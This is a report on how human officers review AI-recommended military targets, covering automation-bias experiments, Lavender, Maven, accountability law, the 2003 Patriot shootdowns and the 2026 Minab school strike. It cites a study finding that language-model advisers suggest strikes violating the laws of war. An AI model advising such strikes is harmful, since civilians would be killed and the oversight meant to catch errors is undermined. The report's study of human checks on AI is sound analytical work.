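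Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols, and then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answers became more confident, even though its agreement was random.

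Military training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those rates cover all the advice, only about half of which was wrong. When it was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and civilians about 18%, according to the paper's statistical model. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% otherwise). Training is a plausible reason for the difference between cadets and civilians, but the study did not isolate its effect. The cadets were volunteers,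 and they took the test three years after the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the distrust. The number of trials in their calculation matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the calculation seems to include rounds in which participants were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

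*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each watched 12 video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and had to shoot only if the stranger was clearly hostile. Some clips carried labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and a label might correctly identify a rifle or misidentify a camera. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the officers' decisions, but with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

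Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the labels partly because the briefing had warned of possible mistakes. But Holbrook's robot also described itself as fallible, and people followed it anyway. The difference more likely arose because the Australian trainees could see the rifle or the camera themselves, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory to rely on. An officer who approves a target from a summary is more like Holbrook's participants.

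In the most realistic experiment, however, participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The experiment, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

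This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but it doesn't establish that they catch the machine's mistakes. If officers approved 80% of wrong targets from human analysts and 70% from software, they would be showing algorithm aversion and still approving most of the errors. People in an experiment also have no daily quota to meet and haven't spent the previous month approving targets from the same system.

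Advice can change people's moral judgments as well as their identification of targets. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then decided how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. Thirty cadets (about 48%) changed their answers, and the share was almost the same for the robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, a program that recommends how many civilian deaths to accept may influence an officer as much as one that picks the target.

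Most evidence about senior officers concerns their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, and when it combined some human control with international oversight. Their stated trust does not show whether they would spot a wrong target at the end of a night shift.

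None of these experiments had serving officers approve targets that a language model recommended. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested language models as military advisers and found a significant risk that they would suggest strikes that violate the laws of war. The choice of model predicted this risk better than any other factor in the study. Switching models should therefore trigger new tests, like any other major software change.

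### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The best-known claim about rushed approval comes from an April 2024 report by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the report, Lavender marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and officers approved some of its recommendations after about 20 seconds.

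The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to The Cove, the army said its systems help human analysts and do not replace them, and dismissed the report's figures as "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also think the account of decisions made within seconds is probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that officers' use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted.

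If officers had spent the reported 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 people reportedly on the list, they would have needed about 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour shifts for one person. Not every approval was reported to be that quick. The reported error rate of about 10% is also disputed. At that rate, 3,700 people on the list would not have belonged there, compared with 370 at a rate of 1%. Neither figure is a count of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

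If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem lies earlier in the process. An officer might spend ten minutes confirming that a person meets the commander's confidence level and approve the target under the rules, even though the level is too low. Investigators would then need to know who set the level, on what evidence, and whether a minister had accepted the expected number of mistakes. The Cove's article argues that if the army had adequate safeguards, as it maintains, it has not documented them in a way that an independent review could check.

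### Review time during the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed how fast such systems can work. US officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Kahn and colleagues write that such software was a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period, and that commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Before the war, a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that used more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

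These figures do not measure how long anyone spent on each target. Planners may have checked many fixed sites, such as air bases, long before the war. But a simple calculation shows that checking targets on the day of the strike leaves little time for each one. The inputs are illustrative and do not describe Maven's actual staffing.

With ten approvers on duty around the clock, there are 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of working time in a day. Divided among 1,000 targets, that is 14.4 minutes each. Keeping ten people on duty at all times takes at least 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Realistic conditions reduce the time further:

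| Conditions, each added to those above | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| Approvers do nothing but review targets | 14.4 |
| Briefings, handovers and breaks take up half their time | 7.2 |
| Half of the targets arrive within four hours | 2.4 during those hours |
| Two people review each target | 1.2 during those hours |

A headquarters could therefore truthfully report an average of more than seven minutes per target even though officers had just over two minutes for each of the 500 targets that arrived at the busiest time.

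The number of mistakes that get through is also easy to estimate:

wrong approvals = targets × error rate × share of errors missed

If the software recommends 1,000 targets, 10% are wrong and the approvers miss half of the errors, they approve 50 wrong targets. If they also approve all 900 correct ones, about one in 19 approved targets is wrong.

The three inputs affect one another. Suppose the software produces 2,000 targets and the number of approvers stays the same. Each target would get half as much review time, and the share of errors missed might rise from 50% to 70%. The approvers would then approve 140 wrong targets, almost three times as many as before, although the volume only doubled and the software's accuracy stayed the same.

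### Remedies and the evidence for them

If a second reviewer also misses half of the errors, and the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the 50 wrong approvals fall to 25. But if both reviewers look at the same summary, the second might miss 80% of what the first missed, and 40 wrong targets would still get through. The second reviewer should therefore work from the source material and write down a conclusion before seeing the software's score or the first reviewer's verdict.

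Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review which found that the best ways to counter automation bias encourage people to verify a system's output independently. That evidence comes from many fields, not specifically from targeting. Having reviewers give their own answer first may not be enough, because participants in Holbrook's experiment did so and then abandoned their answer when the robot disagreed. When a reviewer and the software disagree, the case should go to a more senior officer, and the reviewer's first answer should stay on file.

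**Uncertainty and source dates.** The file on the warehouse should give the date of the latest image, the date and accuracy of the phone location, and any other plausible use of the building. War on the Rocks argues that military doctrine should require systems to show rival explanations and alternative targets, even if this slows the decision.

The experiments give this idea mixed support. More detail made the Israeli participants as willing to accept AI information as human intelligence, and the abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful. But greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A plain statement such as "last seen 19 days ago" may help an approver more than a chart of how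 the algorithm weighted its inputs.

**Seeded test errors.** Supervisors can mix recommendations they know are wrong into the normal flow and count how many the approvers catch. Airport security similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. This measures the share of errors that approvers miss, which nobody can otherwise know until after a strike.

A few tests are not enough to measure how often approvers miss errors. If they miss 10 of 20 seeded errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If they miss 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The seeded cases should resemble the software's real mistakes, since catching an obviously absurd target proves little. They also need a technical block that prevents anyone from attacking them, because the test could otherwise kill someone.

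No experiment described here tested seeding with military approvers. The idea has indirect support, because people seem to become less careful when a system is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues quote a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving the software could therefore weaken the human check, unless something keeps the approvers alert.

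**Minimum review time and caps on volume.** A rule that every target must get at least 20 minutes of one approver's time would limit ten approvers to 720 targets a day, even if they worked around the clock. Unless the number of targets is also capped or more approvers are added, officers will be under pressure to ignore the rule. They can also comply without reviewing anything, by leaving a file open for 20 minutes. More time is useful only if there is evidence to examine. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked and still deferred to the robot.

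Shereshevsky and the law scholar Yuval Shany have proposed limits on the strikes themselves. One option would permit AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets. Another would presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. Neither proposal has been tested. An army could begin with a daily cap that a named commander may raise in an emergency after recording the reason.

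Supervisors should track how often approvers reject recommended targets. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and approvers catch half of them, they should reject at least 5%. A unit that rejects one in 1,000 either has very accurate software or is not checking properly. Supervisors cannot tell which from the rejection rate alone, and the rate is easy to manipulate. An officer who rejected every twentieth target without opening the file would also reach 5%, but would catch only about one error in 20. Supervisors should therefore compare the rate with the results of seeded tests and later strike assessments, and break it down by officer, time of day and software version. A sudden drop after an update, or in the last two hours of a shift, would be a reason to slow down. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also calls for attention to how armed forces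 monitor AI malfunctions, and rejected targets are an obvious place to look for them.

### Procedures that a unit can adopt itself

Most of these remedies need new software, more staff or an order from headquarters. The Cove's article proposes five procedures that an Australian unit could try before its next exercise:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and any concern about the data. The commander repeats each item before authorising the strike.
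- Staff flag a target if the training data are of unknown origin, an ally supplied them, or someone has recently updated the model. The flag does not stop the strike, but it requires more documentation and may trigger a review afterwards.
- A second officer must approve any strike above a set level of risk to civilians, or any that an ally's system recommended.
- The legal officer asks five standard questions, and the commander acknowledges them.
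- After each AI-recommended strike, the unit records the model, its confidence score and the evidence that people used to verify the target. A higher formation then looks for patterns across these records.

Nobody appears to have tested these procedures, and the article offers them as a starting point for discussion. The first lawyer's question is probably the most useful part, because it asks whether the target would be lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". An officer who cannot answer it learns that the unit has not verified the target. Reading out a model's name and score, by contrast, could soon become a formality.

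Time is again the main obstacle. In the article's own scenario, the legal officer has 30 seconds, or six seconds for each of the five questions. The procedures would work better if a unit could postpone any strike that did not have to happen immediately, and if commanders accepted that some targets would get away.

### The case that AI support protects civilians

Rejecting a machine's advice can also kill civilians. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. An approval process that teaches officers to distrust every recommendation would make such mistakes more likely.

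Supporters also argue that AI can detect civilians whom people would overlook. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that use groups of sensors and patterns of daily activity to detect people passing through an area, or that recognise the symbols displayed on humanitarian sites. These systems can issue a warning or pause an attack. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, in ideal conditions, software could take over technical work and leave people more time to check that an attack is legal.

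Küsters and Conradie accept that greater precision could in theory save lives, but they see no evidence that it has and argue that the available evidence points the other way. Precision means little, they write, if the number of targets, the speed of the process and the incentives leave people without the time to catch mistakes. An increase in the number of targets can easily outweigh a lower error rate. Suppose an army considers 200 targets a week with a 10% error rate, and its approvers miss half of the errors. They approve ten wrong targets a week. If new software cuts the error rate to 4% but raises the number of targets to 1,000, and the approvers still miss half of the errors, they approve 20.

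Counting only errors also understates the harm, because a lawful strike on a correctly identified target can kill civilians too. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. The laws of war permit but do not require attacks on such targets. In the past, an army's limited ability to find targets also limited the number of strikes. Shereshevsky admits that nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would have shown more restraint without the software.

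The argument for protecting civilians is therefore strongest when armies use AI to look for reasons not to attack. If software wrongly reports a family near the warehouse, the usual result is a delay, but a wrong recommendation to strike can kill the people inside. Approvers would still have to avoid treating the absence of a warning as proof that the area is clear. Failing to act because a system gave no alert is also a recognised form of automation bias, and the West Point experiment was not designed to measure it.

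## Investigating harm and holding people responsible

When an officer approves the wrong target or a drone attacks an ambulance, someone has to find out why and decide who is responsible. Investigators of an ordinary shooting can start with the person who fired, but the operator of an AI-enabled weapon may have known very little about the target. The mistake may have begun years earlier, in a test report or a database entry.

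### Who could answer for a wrong attack

Suppose the armoured-vehicle drone destroys an ambulance on a farm track, killing the driver and a patient. Five parties could be responsible:

| Party | Possible fault | How they could answer for it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Entered the wrong area or ignored a warning | Court martial or disciplinary hearing | May have been unable to see or stop the attack |
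| Commander | Authorised the mission without recent information about the area | Court martial, criminal trial or loss of command | A careful decision can still end badly |
| Approving official | Accepted tests that included no ambulances | Dismissal or questioning by legislators | Several officials sign, and some may have left |
| Developer | Hid a known fault | Civil or criminal court | The law often protects military contractors |
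| State | Its forces broke the laws of war | Claims by victims or other states | Immunity and secrecy |

Few mistakes of this kind are war crimes. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects intentionally, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that even gross negligence does not count as intent. An attack can still break the laws of war if nobody took reasonable steps to check the target. The state has then violated its obligations, even if no individual has committed a war crime.

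Military law has offences that are easier to prove. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court martial can convict someone of dereliction of duty for neglecting a duty they knew or should have known about. Prosecutors do not have to prove any wish to harm civilians. But Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, according to Just Security. A captain who skipped a required check could be tried under it, but a civilian analyst who left an error in a database or an under secretary who approved the drone could not.

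Developers have strong protection from liability in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. After the warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the victims sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat.

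### Command responsibility and a machine

Command responsibility applies when commanders fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I (ICRC, *Article 86*, 1977) does not excuse superiors who knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, report them and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* (Public.Law) sets out a similar rule for the International Criminal Court.

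| Element | A soldier who shoots prisoners | A drone that attacks an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| The commander has effective control over subordinates | The soldier is under the commander's orders | The treaties mean people, and a drone is equipment |
| A subordinate commits a crime | Killing prisoners is a war crime | A drone cannot form the intent that the crime requires |
| The commander knew or should have known | Other soldiers reported earlier shootings | Tests or earlier missions revealed the fault |
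| The commander failed to take reasonable measures | The commander left the soldier on duty | The commander kept launching the drone |

Article 28 also requires the crime to result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The elements of knowledge and reasonable measures suit a machine fairly well, since a commander can know about a drone's faults and act on them. But the doctrine does not apply to a drone's actions, because a drone is not a subordinate and does not commit crimes.

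Command responsibility still applies when a person misuses an AI-enabled weapon. If a lieutenant deliberately sends a drone to attack vehicles in a refugee camp, and a colonel knows of the plan and does nothing, the colonel can be liable for the lieutenant's crime. A commander who personally launches the drone to kill civilians is directly guilty.

The protocol covers more conduct than the Rome Statute because Article 86 refers to any "breach", and to disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility. A staff officer who approves a recommended target without checking it may breach the duty to take precautions without committing a crime. A superior who had evidence of such approvals and ignored it could then face discipline, which makes the protocol more useful for cases involving AI decision support.

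Article 28 also makes the elected leaders at the top of a democratic chain of command harder to prosecute than the officers below them. A military commander is liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about, but a civilian superior is liable only if they knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that subordinates were committing crimes.

Some lawyers would extend the doctrine of command responsibility to cover autonomous weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that the doctrine fails for these weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but he also proposes using it against commanders who should have known that a system was likely to misidentify civilians. Judges would then have to treat the weapon as a subordinate, but the Rome Statute requires them to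 interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy.

Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine more cautiously in *Command Responsibility*, as a standard for design. Miller argues that commanders can command responsibly only if they can understand what an autonomous weapon does, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. An army that cannot explain a weapon's mistakes would have to severely restrict its use or stop using it.

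### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument runs as follows:

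1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. Blaming the designers would be unfair if they warned the military about the risk, and if the machine learns and makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. Blaming the commander would be unfair because the commander's orders did not determine what the machine chose. The more autonomous the machine, the weaker the case against the commander.
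4. Blaming the machine would be pointless because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Since nobody else remains, using such a weapon is unethical.

Sparrow had in mind machines that make real choices but are not moral persons, and compared them to child soldiers, who also act for themselves without being fully responsible. A drone that confuses an ambulance with a tank is closer to a faulty missile. Sparrow's argument is therefore weaker against most current weapons than against a future system that receives a broad goal and works out how to achieve it.

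One reply to the claim that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap is that whoever launches an unpredictable weapon is at fault for launching it, whatever it then does. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that nobody can ethically or legally use a system they cannot reliably understand in the circumstances. Filler attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", because an institution chose to field the weapon and decided how to supervise it.

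That reply works for reckless commanders but not for careful ones. Suppose the commander relied on sound tests and accepted a 22% chance of at least one wrong attack when issuing the order that left out the main road. If the drone then hits an ambulance, the commander may still have done everything the law required, in which case any punishment would be for bad luck.

Miller accepts this outcome and compares it to a guidance failure in a satellite-guided bomb. The first such accident may break no law, but the commander must then investigate and take reasonable steps to prevent another. On this view, a commander who keeps using the bombs without doing so could be criminally liable, because any accident after the first is foreseeable.

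Responsibility depends heavily on how broadly investigators describe the fault. If a drone attacks an ambulance at dusk and later a school bus in snow, an army could call these two unforeseeable accidents or one repeated failure to recognise large civilian vehicles. Investigators should use the broader description unless they have good evidence that the causes differ. Otherwise, an army could excuse a long series of similar accidents by calling each one the first of its kind.

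Miller concedes that the first victims may die without anyone being at fault, which conflicts with the first step of Sparrow's argument. Ordinary wars include such deaths, and few people conclude that guided bombs are unethical for that reason. Sparrow's supporters can reply that a machine's choice of victim is more like a decision than an accident. But a democracy can require someone to explain a death and correct its cause without finding that person guilty, which is all the answerability test requires.

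### State liability and war torts

A second reply to Sparrow is that the state is liable even if no individual is. ICRC's *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (Article 91)* makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and liable for compensation "if the case demands". According to the commentary in ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, this includes acts that go against orders.

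Mako doubts that victims can easily attribute an unpredictable machine's actions to a state. The difficulty seems overstated when a soldier launched the drone, because the launch is plainly an act of the armed forces. Proving that the launch broke the law is harder. The United States holds that an attack is lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief about the target, so a careful mistake may create no liability. Mako is more persuasive about the practical barriers. State immunity blocks many claims, and victims may not have access to the classified design and training data that would prove their case.

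In *War Torts* (2016), the law scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states strictly liable for serious violations of the laws of war that their autonomous weapons cause. Victims would not have to prove that anyone had been reckless or careless. Domestic law distinguishes crimes, which deserve punishment, from torts, which are wrongs that require compensation. International law has a developed list of war crimes but no comparable law of war torts.

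Strict liability could also change how armies plan. Suppose a defence ministry had to pay $2 million for each wrong attack. The first draft of the drone order, averaging one wrong attack per mission, would cost an average of $2 million per mission. The tighter order, averaging 0.25, would cost $500,000. Planners would have a financial reason to prefer the tighter order even if no court could punish a commander for either one.

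The incentive works only if the payment comes out of the decision-makers' own budget. A rich state might also treat compensation as a routine cost of war. Governments that refused even to "negotiate" in Geneva are unlikely to accept automatic liability soon.

A legislature does not need a treaty to make it an offence to recklessly approve or launch an autonomous weapon. The offence could apply to civilian officials and company executives, whom Article 92 does not cover. It would have to allow reasonable risks, because officers afraid of prosecution might choose a less accurate weapon whose mistakes are easier to excuse. Filler argues that a commander who refuses to use AI that could have spared civilians also bears some responsibility for the harm.

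### When a powerless operator takes the blame

The opposite danger is that investigators find someone to blame too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person may absorb the blame and protect the technology and its owners, despite having had little control. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on operator errors, although confusing controls or automation had helped to cause those errors.

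The officer with 90 seconds to approve an allied system's recommendation could easily end up in this position. The officer's name is on the approval, while the people who chose the data, set the score threshold and demanded 100 targets a day are harder to trace. Filler warns that senior leaders can claim they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes accountability down the hierarchy.

Detailed records can make this worse if they cover only the last step. A log may show to the second when an operator clicked "approve" but not who decided that 20 seconds was enough, so an army can have excellent traceability and still punish the wrong person. Filler distinguishes traceability, which means being able to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which means that a person must answer for the result.

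Before blaming an operator, investigators should establish whether that person had information that the target was wrong, enough time to use it, and authority to stop the attack without being punished for delay. If any of these was missing, they should look at whoever designed the job that way.

Blame can also move up the chain of command, as it does in navies. Filler writes that a US Navy captain who was asleep during a negligent collision can still lose command for failing to build a crew that could operate safely without constant supervision. Removing an officer from command does not require proof of a crime, so it suits many AI failures better than a trial does.

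### Records that must exist before an attack

Investigators cannot recover information that nobody saved. Each use of an AI-enabled weapon should leave at least these records:

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Software version, settings and score threshold | Which system was running, and who had changed it |
| Input data, with dates and sources | Whether old or false information caused the error |
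| The screen as each person saw it | What the analyst, lawyer and commander could have known |
| Warnings, and who dismissed them | Whether anyone had notice of the problem |
| Orders and approvals, with names and times | Who decided, and how long they took |
| Test reports and known faults | Whether the mistake was foreseeable |
| Earlier accidents and near misses | Whether the army had failed to correct a known problem |

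Lack of storage is a poor excuse for not keeping target files. If each file took up 100 megabytes, a headquarters that handled 1,000 targets a day would need 100 gigabytes for a day's files, which would fit on one memory card.

A drone that destroys itself can transmit its last images only if it has a communications link. Otherwise, investigators depend on the mission order, an exact copy of the drone's software and a later inspection of the area. The unit that operated the drone should not hold the only copy of any of these records, because its members may be under investigation. An inspector general or another office outside the operational command can keep a second copy that nobody in the unit can alter.

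### How to investigate

Headquarters should first preserve the evidence by suspending automatic deletion, freezing the software version and copying every relevant database before anyone corrects it. An analyst who updates the entry for a building after an attack may destroy the proof of what the entry used to contain. Headquarters should also stop similar missions until someone has judged whether the error could recur.

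Investigators reconstruct what each person saw and in what order. They should interview the participants separately and compare their accounts with the saved screens, because a commander may remember a clear warning that the system displayed only to an analyst.

To separate a system fault from a human one, they can run the same software on the same data:

- If it makes the same error on accurate, recent data, the fault is probably in the model, and investigators should ask whether testers knew about it.
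- If it gives the right answer once someone supplies current data, the fault is in the data or in the process for updating them.
- If the original output was correct, or carried a warning, investigators should ask why people overrode it.

These causes often occur together. Software can also work exactly as its designers intended and still cause harm because conditions have changed.

Investigators can use a substitution test to judge an individual officer's decision. They give the same file, mixed with others, to 20 officers with similar training who do not know what happened. If 18 approve the target, the original officer did what most colleagues would have done, and the remedy is to change the file, the training or the time allowed. If only two approve it, the case for discipline is stronger.

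Investigators should come from outside the command that carried out the attack. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* proposes independent inquiries with binding access to evidence, modeled on international aviation rules. Aviation inquiries are meant to prevent accidents and leave blame to other proceedings, so witnesses can speak more frankly. A democracy also needs to assign blame, so it may need two inquiries that share physical evidence but not confidential statements. The US Air Force already does this after serious crashes, with a confidential safety investigation and a separate one whose report it publishes.

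A ministry can publicly confirm that its forces carried out an attack long before it decides who was at fault. The final report should list the causes, the sanctions and the changes made, and explain any deletions. Governments can also pay compensation without admitting legal liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655.

The last step is correction, which means searching for the same fault elsewhere. If an old database entry caused one wrong attack, staff should check every other entry of the same age before using it.

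### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot missile batteries accidentally shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of a board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic identification request, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

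The board found causes beyond the crew's actions. The computer's criteria were broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat that Iraq posed. Training had not prepared the crew well for false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

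The crew could have prevented the deaths by holding fire, so they had some control. But another crew with the same training, screen and minute to decide would probably have fired too. The people who set the criteria, planned the training and sent the battery into action without its equipment had more time and better alternatives. Blaming only the crew would have made them a moral crumple zone, meaning people who take the blame for a system they had little control over.

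The second accident is closer to a responsibility gap. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), commanders had responded to the first accident by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. When a false ballistic-missile track appeared on 2 April, a battalion headquarters told a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once, although nobody had ordered it to.

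By Miller's reasoning, the second accident was much easier to foresee than the first. Commanders had known for ten days that a Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. The standby order was a precaution, but it depended on everyone remembering what automatic mode would do once the launchers were ready. In the commanders' defence, Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at the time, and switching the Patriots off could also have led to deaths.

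In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, found that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board called for more operator involvement and control. The advice was sound but came almost two years after both accidents. A short interim inquiry into automatic mode, in the ten days between them, might have been more useful than the full report.

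### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. According to Just Security, researchers located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base that day, and experts found that fragments from the site were consistent with one. The United States is the only country in the war known to have these missiles.

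The building had once belonged to the base, but satellite images show that it had been separate for about a decade. A Washington Post analysis published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates its separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

The death toll is less certain. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, while other counts put the number of children killed at around 120. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. According to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that room. Investigators therefore need to establish whether anyone could have reassessed the target between missiles.

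### What officials and companies have told the press

Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had reportedly used outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency without checking it against current images.

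Later reports suggest that people had recorded the danger. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the strike's planners because the relevant systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence for "expediency". These warnings were built into the software that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

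Officials have given different accounts of the role of AI. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human analysts had missed the changes. They believed the base was on a target list the military had compiled over decades. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays that report, but its headline goes further than the review's finding.

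Both accounts could be true. AI may not have chosen the school, but staff may have relied on software for checks that people used to do. On the first day of the war, the Maven system, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets. No public evidence shows whether the school was among them.

The companies have said little that settles the matter. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Neither statement can replace the logs. A supplier that cannot see how a customer used its model cannot determine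 whether the model failed.

### Who could be responsible for Minab

The sailors who launched the missiles probably had coordinates but could not see the school, so the case for blaming them is the weakest. The analysts who maintained the target data had a duty to keep it current, but their systems did not pass on a colleague's note. If the reports about bypassed warnings are accurate, the commanders who approved the targets had the clearest opportunity to prevent the strike.

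The warnings matter legally, but they do not prove a war crime. They reportedly told commanders that intelligence was old, which is different from telling them that a particular building was a school. Prosecutors would still struggle to show that anyone intended to attack civilians. And without an underlying crime, command responsibility under the Rome Statute fails even if a commander should have known better. (The United States is not a party to the statute.)

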